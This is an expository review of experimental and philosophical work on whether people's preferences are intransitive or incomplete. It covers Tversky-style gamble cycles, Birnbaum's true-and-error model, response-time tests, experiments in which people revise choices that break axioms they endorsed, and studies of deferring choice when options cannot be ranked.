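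They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and prizes adjusted for inflation. Each student also chose among a second set of money gambles, all worth the same on average, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and paperbacks. With 54 sets of answers, a test at the 5% level should flag two or three by chance. It flagged two, both from the same student and both significant at the 1% level, so this student may have been a real exception.

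This test is easy to pass, though. Someone who flips a coin for every answer passes with a total of 1.5. In the second set of money gambles, one student whose answers fitted the model perfectly produced 49 circular triads out of 200, when guessing would produce about 50. The format may also have added cycles, because the students could not declare a tie or decline to choose.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows that even someone whose preferences are always cyclic can pass the test. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 sessions out of 100, and has the reverse cycle in the other 34. Every session is cyclic, but each of the three percentages is 66%, and they add up to only 1.98. The advisor's percentages are almost the same. A researcher has to look at which answers occur together to tell the two women apart, and percentages for single pairs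 don't include that information.

### Allowing for mistakes

The triangle inequality can also misclassify someone in the other direction, as having intransitive preferences when she has one fixed ranking and sometimes slips. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who ranks A over B over C but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. Her probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2.

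For someone with this ranking, the total is 2, plus the error rate for A and C, minus the other two error rates. It exceeds 2 only if they make errors more often on A and C than on the other two pairs combined. This would be unusual, because A and C are the furthest apart in their ranking, and people normally find such options easier to compare. But ruling it out requires measuring the error rates.

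Birnbaum's true-and-error model does this by using questions that people answer twice in the same session. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may or may not be cyclic, stay fixed within the session. She misreports each one with some probability e, which is below one half, and her errors are independent. Her two answers to a question differ if she gets the first right and the second wrong, or the other way round. Whatever she truly prefers, then,

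P(two answers differ) = 2e(1 − e)

If 20% of repeated answers flip, e is about 0.11.

Errors at that rate will sometimes produce a cycle, but rarely the same cycle twice. If people make each choice twice, someone who truly ranks A over B over C will report "A over B, B over C, C over A" both times with a probability below 1%, while someone who really has that cyclic preference will do so about half the time. So if many people repeat the same cycle, random error is a poor explanation for it.

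Tversky's gambles produce almost no real cycles when analyzed by this method. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave 327 people versions of the gambles with prizes a hundred times as large. They estimated that about 1% had cyclic preferences. More than half of the participants changed at most one of their ten answers when asked again, and 77% of this group shared the same transitive pattern.

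Regenwetter and colleagues treat every answer as an independent draw from a person's stock of rankings. In Birnbaum's model, the person's preferences stay the same for a while and only the errors are independent. His reanalysis of the Regenwetter team's experiment supports him on this point. For 15 of the 18 students, two rounds of answers tended to be more alike the closer together they came. Independent draws would not produce this pattern, so people's preferences probably drift during a long experiment.

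One of the 18 students also came close to Tversky's original pattern. Among four of the five gambles, this student took the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair at least 80% of the time, but took the better odds 80% of the time when choosing between the first gamble and the last. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. Someone switching independently among rankings would produce it that often less than 1% of the time. But this may still be luck, because the pattern could have appeared in any of the 18 students and in any of the five possible sets of four gambles.

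In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna suspected that people follow a different rule, choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more than the other. They designed sets of three gambles for which this rule produces a cycle. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. They gave 100 people 11 such sets, twice each, and found answers that appeared to violate both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

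Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, agreed that some of the cycles were real but found that most ran opposite to the direction Butler and Pogrebna had predicted. For the three gambles above, 26 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z both times, and nobody repeated the predicted cycle. He found convincing cycles in 3 of the 11 sets and estimated that 34% to 51% of people had cyclic preferences in those sets. The average across all 11 sets was 18%. These cycles ran in the direction that regret theory implies.

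The 51% estimate is shaky because the model fitted the set described above badly. The model assumes that people's preferences were the same both times, but Butler and Pogrebna had asked everyone to rank the three gambles in between. The number of people who gave the common cycle fell from 59 to 39, and the number who gave the reverse cycle rose from 0 to 18. Ranking the gambles may have changed some people's preferences. Still, a pattern that 26 out of 100 people repeated exactly is hard to explain as random error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite later work in which Birnbaum found cyclic patterns, at least part of the time, in 7 out of 22 people.

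### What response times add

All these verdicts depend on which model is used to describe how people's answers vary. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention two reanalyses of the same experiment with 30 participants. In one, models that allow cycles best described 7 participants. In the other, such a model fit 14 well. They used the time people take to answer to develop a test that holds for a very wide class of models.

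In a random utility model, a choice depends on how much more a person values one option than the other at that moment, which varies from one occasion to the next. The person prefers A to B if they value A more on average. The option they choose more often may therefore not be the one they prefer. Suppose they value A 1 point more than B on 60% of occasions, and B 3 points more than A on the other 40%. They usually choose A, but they prefer B, which they value 0.6 points more on average. Response times can reveal this, because people decide faster when the difference in value is large. This person would choose B quickly and A slowly.

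So their test requires more than a majority for A. Whatever time limit t one sets, the answers that came within it must include at least as many for A as for B:

P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every t

Here P(A) is the share of all answers that favour A, and F_A(t) is the fraction of those answers that took no longer than t. If bigger leads always mean faster answers, the condition implies that, for any given size, A leads by at least that much at least as often as B does. Summed over all sizes, this means A's average lead cannot be negative. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count a cycle as real only if every preference in it meets the condition.

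For someone like the advisor, suppose each place in a ranking is worth one point. Under the rankings ABC and CAB, A is ahead of B by one point, and under BCA, B is ahead of A by two. She chooses B less often but faster, because the gap is larger, so the test does not count her as preferring A.

The researchers applied the test to two earlier experiments with simple one-prize gambles. In the first, 60 people answered each question 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people answered each question 20 times in a brain scanner. A possible cycle links three or more options, and the test could classify it only if it established the preference in every linked pair. This was true of 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, 19% in the first and 14% in the second were real violations of transitivity.

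One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of occasions. He chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 on 90% of occasions, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one on 60%. These proportions add up to 2.15, the same total that errors alone produced in the earlier example. But here the response times supported the majority choice in all three pairs, so the researchers classed the cycle as real.

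Of all possible cycles, including those the method could not classify, very roughly 4% were violations in the first experiment and 7% in the second. If the method is sound, these figures are minimums, because some of the unclassified cycles may also be violations.

The test relies heavily on the assumption that people choose more slowly when they are closer to indifference. If response times revealed nothing about strength of preference, the test could only show whether a person chooses A at least half the time, which is weak stochastic transitivity again. Plenty of evidence supports the assumption in general, including for choices between gambles, but it could fail for Tversky's neighbouring gambles. Someone who sees two discs that look the same and picks the bigger prize will answer quickly, even if she would hardly mind getting the other gamble. She would be quick because her rule is easy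 to apply, but the method would treat her speed as a sign of strong preference.

The method also assumes that errors average out to zero, so a bias that always runs in one direction, such as one caused by the layout of the question, would count as part of the preference. The preferences that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call "genuinely nontransitive" could therefore include method effects. They did check for some distortions. Violations were about as common in the second half of a session as in the first, which counts against fatigue as a cause, and a four-second time limit made no significant difference.

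The small number of repetitions is a more serious problem. The theorem applies to a person's true choice percentages and response times, but the researchers estimated these from a limited number of answers and treated the estimates as exact. The participant in the scanner preferred $450 to $400 on 12 occasions out of 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often a quarter of the time. If someone flips a coin for every answer and takes a random time over each, then with 20 answers per pair, one option will be chosen at least as often as the other within every time limit in about 35% of pairs. The test will then indicate a preference that does not exist. With 12 answers per pair, this happens in about 45% of pairs. When it happens in all three pairs of a triad, the false preferences will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

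These figures are for raw counts, and the researchers smoothed the response times first, so the exact rates would differ. Their participants were clearly not guessing, since the method settled 77% of choices in the second experiment. But shares of 19% and 14% are low enough that sampling error could explain much of them. Simulating people with transitive preferences who give the same number of answers would show how much.

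### Small steps that do not add up

In the cycles that survive these tests, people often accept a series of small trade-offs but then choose the first option over the last when they compare the two directly. Tversky's participants chose the bigger prize in each small trade-off and the better odds in the direct comparison, while the participant in the scanner did the opposite.

This makes it unlikely that Tversky's original rule explains all of them, and the rule has done badly in direct tests. If people compare gambles one feature at a time, a feature that both gambles share should not affect their choice. Birnbaum describes a test in which one gamble pays $4.25 or $3.25 and the other pays $7.25 or $1.25. An estimated 95% of people preferred the first when both gambles had a 5% chance of paying the higher amount, but only 7% did when both had a 95% chance. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people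 whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky's more general model, in which people weigh the differences on every feature, also implies that shared features should not matter, so this evidence counts against it too. But it does better with one-prize gambles like Tversky's. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a simplified version that fits most people's choices in six replications of his experiment, including those of many who broke weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts.

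Birnbaum suspects that Tversky found a few real violations, but that an illusion caused them. If two discs look identical, people will treat the chances of winning as equal, even if they are otherwise good at combining odds and prizes. The cycle would then be a method effect, and printing the odds as numbers might remove it. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) provides more evidence that presentation matters. Its three experiments found violations, using the kind of analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but people's choices were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole.

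Most of these experiments use options that researchers designed to produce cycles, so they are weak evidence of how common cycles are elsewhere. Slides from a doctoral defence, *Forsgren viva*, estimate that across ten everyday categories, close to 100% of people satisfied an even stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices.

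Some philosophers think that chains of small steps can reveal cycles in value itself, not just in people's choices. In the 1990s, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive. A year of agony seems better than a hundred years of very slightly milder pain, which in turn seem better than ten thousand years of pain that is slightly milder again. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than a mild headache, though it lasts for an immense time. But that headache seems better than the year of agony, even though each step seemed to make things worse.

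John Broome defends the main reply in *Weighing Lives* (2004), arguing that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, and "better" works the same way. At least one judgement in the chain must therefore be false, even if nobody can say which. Temkin answers that a person's height stays the same whoever she is compared with, but what makes one outcome better may depend on the alternative. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve give a reason to distrust the individual judgements: people treat two similar pains as equally bad and decide by how long they last. Tversky suspected much the same shortcut in students choosing between gambles worth less than two dollars. If it misleads people there, their judgements about ten thousand years of pain are weak evidence that "better than" is cyclic.

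## Do people see their own inconsistent choices as mistakes?

One way to find out whether a contradiction is a mistake is to show it to the person who gave the answers and see whether she changes any of them. If she changes one, she probably regards it as a mistake. If she understands the conflict and keeps every answer, it is harder to call any of them a mistake.

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke the independence axiom, which was part of his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error. Savage accepted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but he thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

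Nielsen and Rehbeck used a simple problem of the same kind in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). The first choice is between a sure $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50. The second is between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option in the first, so the axiom requires the same choice both times. But many people take the sure $10 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $13.50 in the second.

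In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would revise their choices to fit the axiom, as Savage had. Their 29 participants answered problems like Allais's. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, those who had obeyed it read an argument for breaking it, and everyone answered again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent experiments with the same result. This is evidence against treating these violations as slips, although some participants may have kept breaking the axiom because they didn't follow the argument for obeying it.

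### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge their own choices by rules they had picked themselves. Their three-stage experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw general rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. The transitivity rule was roughly "if you choose A over B and B over C, we will choose A over C for you". For each rule, participants decided whether to let the experimenters apply it for them or to make the final choice themselves. Any decision in the experiment could be the one that determined their pay, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

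Nielsen and Rehbeck checked whether people might accept any official-looking rule, or accept rules to save effort. For each axiom, they included a control rule that stated the opposite. The control for transitivity was "if you choose A over B and B over C, we will choose C over A for you". Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time.

In the second stage, they made 33 choices between gambles, based on problems that had produced inconsistent choices in earlier studies. Accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. When they had accepted a rule, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% when they had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

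In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table shows what they did about the six real rules. In the few remaining cases, they mostly changed a choice but still broke the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choice to fit | Dropped rule | Did nothing |
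|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the same answer when a question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | if you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | if you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | changing an outcome that two gambles share doesn't change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
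| Independence | mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | you pick a gamble that is more likely to beat any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

People resolved 277 of the 468 conflicts, 218 of them (79%) by changing a choice and the rest by dropping the rule. With the control rules, they resolved 69 of 124 conflicts, only 25 of them (36%) by changing a choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their violations as mistakes. But the 79% covers only the resolved conflicts, and people changed a choice in slightly fewer than half of all 468.

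### Conflicts that people left alone

People who left their inconsistent choices unchanged may not have been defending them. In one dominance question from Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, the better gamble offered an 80% chance of $11, a 19% chance of $2 and a 1% chance of $1. The worse one offered a 61% chance of $11, an 18% chance of $10.25 and a 21% chance of $1. The better gamble is more likely to pay at least $2, at least $10.25 and at least $11, yet 48 people who had accepted the dominance rule chose the worse one. After reading an explanation of the conflict, 26 of them did nothing, 11 dropped the rule and only 10 switched to the better gamble. It is hard to think of a good reason to prefer the worse gamble, so many of the 26 had probably missed the point or stopped caring.

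Participants seem to have left some conflicts unresolved partly because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They did nothing about 33% of the conflicts they saw first and 65% of those they saw last.

### Which rules do people return to?

The overall comparison gives most weight to people with many conflicts and to rules that came up in many questions. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data rule by rule, giving equal weight to each person who had broken a rule. They found that people changed their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its control in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

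This doesn't mean people stood by their violations of the other four rules. Participants corrected 41 of the 52 violations of consistency, and nobody dropped the rule. But so few people had accepted the control for that rule that there were only seven control conflicts to compare, a problem Bayle and colleagues acknowledge.

The result for independence is better supported. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on that axiom, 500 people changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in another 31%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence as a standard, which would explain why Slovic and Tversky's participants weren't persuaded. They also suggest that people have trouble recognising violations of rules that involve mixtures of gambles. The revisions alone don't show which explanation is right.

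Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted and broken the real rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control. The effect is real but smaller than in the original study, where the same figures were 71% and 17%. The new participants may also have paid less attention, since 78% accepted the real rule and 51% accepted its opposite, which means at least 29% accepted both.

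They did not test transitivity again because too few people in the original experiment had accepted its control. Only 11% had done so, which is about a dozen people. There are other reasons to be cautious about the transitivity result:

- Of the 41 violations, 32 came from a single set of questions, in which people chose between a gamble and sure sums from $14 to $16.50, in steps of 50 cents. Someone who takes $14.50 over the gamble but the gamble over $15 has contradicted herself, since $15 is better than $14.50. This is an easy slip to make and to disown. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not use these questions for the control rule, so the comparison was not like for like.
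- Only nine violations came from sets of three gambles meant to produce cycles. People corrected five of them.
- Changing any one choice in a cycle of three makes the choices transitive. But someone with transitive choices can produce a cycle only by reversing one particular choice, between the best option and the worst. Even people who changed one answer at random would therefore fit the transitivity rule three times as often as its control.

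These results show that people like transitivity as a principle and will correct careless violations of it. They provide very little evidence about whether someone with a persistent cycle, like the participant whose response times supported all three preferences, would want to give it up.

### People who never wanted the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. They suspected that putting absurd control rules next to sensible ones had made the sensible ones look better, so they left the controls out. They also objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, which excluded those most likely to reject it. In their experiment, 237 participants in Bonn reviewed all their choices, whether or not they had accepted the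 rules or broken them.

The researchers chose gambles where people might have a reason to break the rules. In this example, a single random draw determines what all three gambles pay.

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who dreads missing out might choose B over A because of the second column, C over B because of the third, and A over C because of the first. Her choices form a cycle, and she can give the same kind of reason for each.

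Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and intentional if she ended up neither endorsing nor following it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. For transitivity, the share was 73%, but it was only 43% among people who had accepted the transitivity rule at the start.

The estimated share of intentional violations therefore depends heavily on how we interpret people who declined a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it has little reason to accept it. If she then breaks it by accident and clicks through the review without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. In 29% of the cases they count as intentional, people had accepted the rule and later dropped it, which looks like a real rejection.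 In the other 71%, people had declined the rule from the start, and their reasons are less clear. The true share of intentional violations is probably lower than 70%, but the experiment still shows that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method leaves out some people who knowingly reject the rules.

### Second thoughts, deference or a new preference?

People who change a choice may be correcting an error, or they may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. To avoid this, Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that they were "under no obligation" to make their choices and rules agree, and that dropping a rule was just as acceptable as changing a choice. Revising mattered enough to 46% of participants that they were willing to give up $1 for the chance to revise choices that conflicted with at least one rule.

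Deference is still a plausible explanation for the online results on independence, where people were as willing to follow the opposite rule as the real one. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 30%. If people changed their choices because they had understood the rule, the more reflective participants should have changed theirs more often.

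A third possibility is that people constructed a new preference during the review. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rules were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that she had changed them all to follow the rules. If she had no clear preference initially, she may have adopted one from the rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as closer to what people want because people have more information when they make them. But showing people a rule next to the choices that break it is also an elicitation method, and it may itself influence what they choose.

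A single one-hour session can't show whether people revised their choices because they had real second thoughts or because they were deferring to what was on the screen. To find out, researchers could bring the same people back a few weeks later and give them new questions without showing the rules. People who had real second thoughts should now break the rules less often than they first did, while those who were only deferring should break them about as often.

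Other experiments let people reconsider without mentioning any rule, which makes deference less likely. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) ran two experiments on the attraction effect. In this effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes people more likely to choose B, which can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants had an incentive to choose quickly but could revise their choice. The options had an objective value, so there was a right answer. People favoured B in the first few seconds, then revised their choices until the effect disappeared or shrank greatly. It persisted only when they were indifferent between the options, and so had no error to correct. Herweg and colleagues list several other studies in which people revisited their choices between gambles without being taught the rules, and usually became more consistent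 with expected utility theory.

A simpler method would be to ask people how confident they are in each choice and treat low confidence as a sign of error. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They found that people with low confidence often did not think they had chosen badly. Some were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, and some were nearly indifferent between the options. Others were unsure what standard to judge the options by, and checking their answer for mistakes might not make them any surer.

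## How can we tell when someone cannot rank two options?

Some people in the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues doubted a choice because they were unsure what standard to judge the options by. Someone in that position may have no ranking of the options. If the question forces her to pick one, her answer looks the same as an answer from someone with a preference.

Asking someone to choose between A and B repeatedly helps only a little. If she picks each about half the time, she probably has no firm preference, but she may consider them equally good or be unable to rank them. Philosophers and economists distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option and asking again.

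### The small-improvement test

A woman can't decide between a job near her parents and a better-paid job abroad. An extra hundred euros a year would make the job abroad more attractive to her, but she still couldn't choose between it and the job near her parents. If she had been indifferent between the original offers, the extra money would have made her prefer the job abroad. The original offers are therefore incomparable for her.

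The test can go wrong when people fail to notice small differences. In 1956 Duncan Luce pointed out that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee. If each cup in a long row has one more grain than the last, a drinker may be indifferent between neighboring cups but not between the first and the last. Suppose the woman notices a difference only if it is worth at least €100 a year to her, and B is worth €60 more to her than A. She can't tell A from B (€60 apart) or B from A+ (€40 apart), but she can tell A from A+ (€100 apart). The test would wrongly classify A and B as incomparable.

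A larger bonus can test whether a €100 threshold explains her indecision. If A and B differ in value by less than €100, and B and A+ do too, then A and A+ differ by less than €200. So if a €500 bonus leaves her undecided, a €100 threshold can't be the reason. Her threshold may be higher when she compares two different jobs than when she compares two salaries for the same job, as Shubatt and Yang's work on large trade-offs would suggest. If it is high enough, there may be little difference between a very imprecise comparison and an inability to compare.

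### What does it mean to be unable to rank them?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. He said the mark of incommensurability is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. In his view, reason doesn't determine which job the woman should take, and she makes no mistake by taking either.

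Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even when someone cannot rank them. She imagines a sculptor who is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, then a series of slightly better sculptors ending with Michelangelo. She thinks one small improvement in talent can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

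John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "better than", like "bald", has no sharp boundary. If the salary for the job abroad rises from nothing, the job is clearly worse at first and clearly better in the end. For some salaries in between, it is neither true nor false that the job is better.

All three philosophers would expect the woman to remain undecided, so her choices can't show which of them is right. Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" and "assertive" incompleteness is easier to study. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues explain in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) that the tentative kind comes from limited information and the assertive kind from unresolved conflicts between values. More facts about the two jobs might end the woman's indecision if it is tentative, but not if it is assertive.

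*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) distinguishes indifference from indecisiveness using only a person's choices. Suppose someone is willing to take either A or B when nothing else is available. She is indifferent if A and B are also interchangeable in all her other choices. She is indecisive if some third option separates them, for instance by beating A but not B, as A+ does. On Eliaz and Ok's account, she still chooses sensibly, by taking any option that nothing else on offer beats.

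One way to end up indecisive is to judge by several standards at once. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set out a model that combines ideas from Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley. The person has a set U of ways to value money and a set Π of probabilities she considers reasonable, and she ranks A at least as high as B only if all of them agree:

E_π[u(A)] ≥ E_π[u(B)] for every u in U and every π in Π

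E_π[u(A)] is the average value of A under the valuation u and the probability π. If A has the higher average value under some combinations of u and π, and B does under others, the person can't rank them.

One gamble in their experiment pays $9 if a dictionary's word of the day is not a verb and $11 if it is. Another pays $14 if the word is not a verb and $2 if it is. If the chance of a verb is π, average winnings are 9 + 2π for the first gamble and 14 − 12π for the second. Someone who cares only about average winnings and is sure that π is 5/14 is indifferent, so adding one cent to both of the second gamble's payoffs would make her prefer it. If she knows only that π is between 30% and 40%, the second gamble is ahead by $10.40 to $9.60 at 30% and behind by $9.20 to $9.80 at 40%. Even adding 50 cents to both of its payoffs would not put it ahead across the whole range, because at 40% it would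 still trail by ten cents.

### How a forced choice produces a cycle

If the woman has to choose from every pair of jobs, she always takes A+ over A. If she flips a coin for each of the other two pairs, the four possible results are equally likely.

| A or B? | A+ or B? | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | A+, A, B |
| B | A+ | A+, B, A |
| B | B | B, A+, A |
| A | B | none: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ |

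She produces a cycle a quarter of the time, even though she has made no mistake and has no cyclic preference. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would choose A+ over B and there would be no cycle. Contradictions become more common with more versions of the same job. If she can't rank B against any of five salaries for the job abroad, only 6 of the 32 possible patterns of choices fit the order of the salaries, so she contradicts herself 81% of the time. Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957, in a passage that Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote, that intransitivities often occur when someone "forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives".

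If she chooses at random between jobs she cannot rank, repeating the questions should reveal it, because her answers about B would change half the time while her choice between A and A+ would never change. But people don't always choose at random in such cases. If she takes whichever job is listed first and the layout stays the same, she will give the same cycle every time, and Birnbaum's true-and-error model would classify it as a real cyclic preference.

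### Can someone exploit her?

A standard argument for having complete preferences is that people without them can be led into a loss. Suppose the woman has A+, and someone offers to swap it for B. She can't rank the two, so she agrees. The same person then offers to swap B for A, and she agrees again. She now has A, which is €100 a year worse than the job she started with. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

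The argument is stronger against cyclic preferences. Someone with a cycle thinks every swap is an improvement, so she would pay a little for each and could keep swapping indefinitely. The woman has no positive reason to make either swap. Michael Mandler replies in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) that she can avoid the loss by remembering her past swaps and refusing A because she once gave up A+. She can also avoid it by keeping what she has unless the alternative is better. Her separate choices may then look intransitive, but nobody can use them to make her worse off.

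However, keeping the status quo can make her miss an improvement. If she starts with A and someone offers her B for A, and then A+ for B, she turns down the first swap and never gets to A+. Both policies also make her choice between A and B depend on what she holds or has given up. Mandler defends the woman against the charge that she is irrational, but an observer who sees one of her choices without that history may still take it for a preference.

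### Paying to put off the choice

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer came close to running the small-improvement test directly in a 2006 experiment described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Participants could commit to a slightly improved gamble, commit to a slightly improved sum of money, or wait a week and then choose between the unimproved versions. The researchers took waiting as a sign of incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) report in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that participants postponed some choices at a small cost, but object that those participants may have valued flexibility. Someone who expects to feel differently next week has a reason to wait even if she has a clear preference today.

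Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied whether letting people postpone some choices makes their other choices more consistent. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed students all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. Some students had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each student chose again from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they picked. Winners who had earlier put off choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

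Of the 154 students who could defer, about a third did so at least once. In this group of 154, 71% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 57% of the 128 students who had to choose. The gap was about the same size in both experiments but was statistically significant only in the pooled data.

People who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. The simulated choices were consistent about 10% of the time for the group that could defer, and almost never for the other group. Subtracting these rates leaves 61% and 57%, so the deferring group's advantage shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4.

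A personality questionnaire provided better evidence. Among the most indecisive third of students, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. This fits the idea that forced choices cause contradictions mainly in people who have trouble ranking the options. However, indecisive students also deferred more, so they made fewer choices that could contradict each other.

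Other motives for deferring are harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, students could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they may have deferred to get information. But students in the second experiment could not try them on, and they deferred about as often. Avoiding effort is a more serious possibility because deferring cost so little. The fee applied only if the computer drew that menu and the student won, so the expected cost in the second experiment was about half a penny. Still, if students only wanted to save effort, they should have deferred more later in the session or when the menus were longer, and they did neither. The design cannot rule out that students wanted flexibility. Changing a choice cost far more than deferring it, so anyone who thought she might change her mind had a good reason to defer.

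Some of the students who had trouble ranking the headsets seem to have worked out a ranking during the session. Those who had to choose became more consistent as they went along, and ignoring everyone's first five choices reduced the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. The students received no new information about the headsets, so thinking about the options can apparently be enough to end tentative incompleteness. In a third experiment, with pairs of money gambles, the option to defer made no significant difference to consistency overall.

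### Choosing more than one option

Eliaz and Ok's definition separates indifference from indecision only if we know when someone would take either option, so an experiment that allows one pick per menu can't apply it. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, therefore let people select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The options were pairs of gift cards worth £20 in total. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), explains the incentives. Participants later made a final choice from one of the menus, and lost some of their cash only if they chose something they hadn't selected before. If they had selected everything, they received an item at random. It was therefore safe to select two equally good options but risky to include a worse one.

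Half of the participants could also defer choosing. Someone with incomplete preferences might defer whenever no option is at least as good as all the others, and select both options when she is indifferent between them. Or she might select every option that no other option beats. Her choices from other menus can then show whether two options she selected together are interchangeable to her.

After Gerasimou excluded nine people who had deferred or selected everything every time, 13% of those who could defer were perfectly consistent, compared with 4% of those who could not. The whole difference came from the 69 people who deferred at least once. Fourteen of them were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who could have deferred but never did, which is about the same rate as among those who could not defer. As with the headsets, those who deferred also made fewer choices.

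People took about 6 seconds to defer when there were two options, 10 when there were three and 13 when there were four. Someone skipping questions to save effort would not have needed to look at the extra options. The defer button was at the bottom of the list, but scrolling past two more lines doesn't account for the extra seven seconds between two options and four.

Gerasimou then looked for the model that best fit each person's 50 answers. Maximizing a complete ranking fit best for 33% of people, and one or the other of the two models with incomplete preferences fit best for 22%. None of the three fit the remaining 45% well, so incompleteness leaves much of the inconsistency unexplained. People selected everything slightly more often when they could not defer, which suggests that some may have been using the random draw to avoid a decision, not because they were indifferent.

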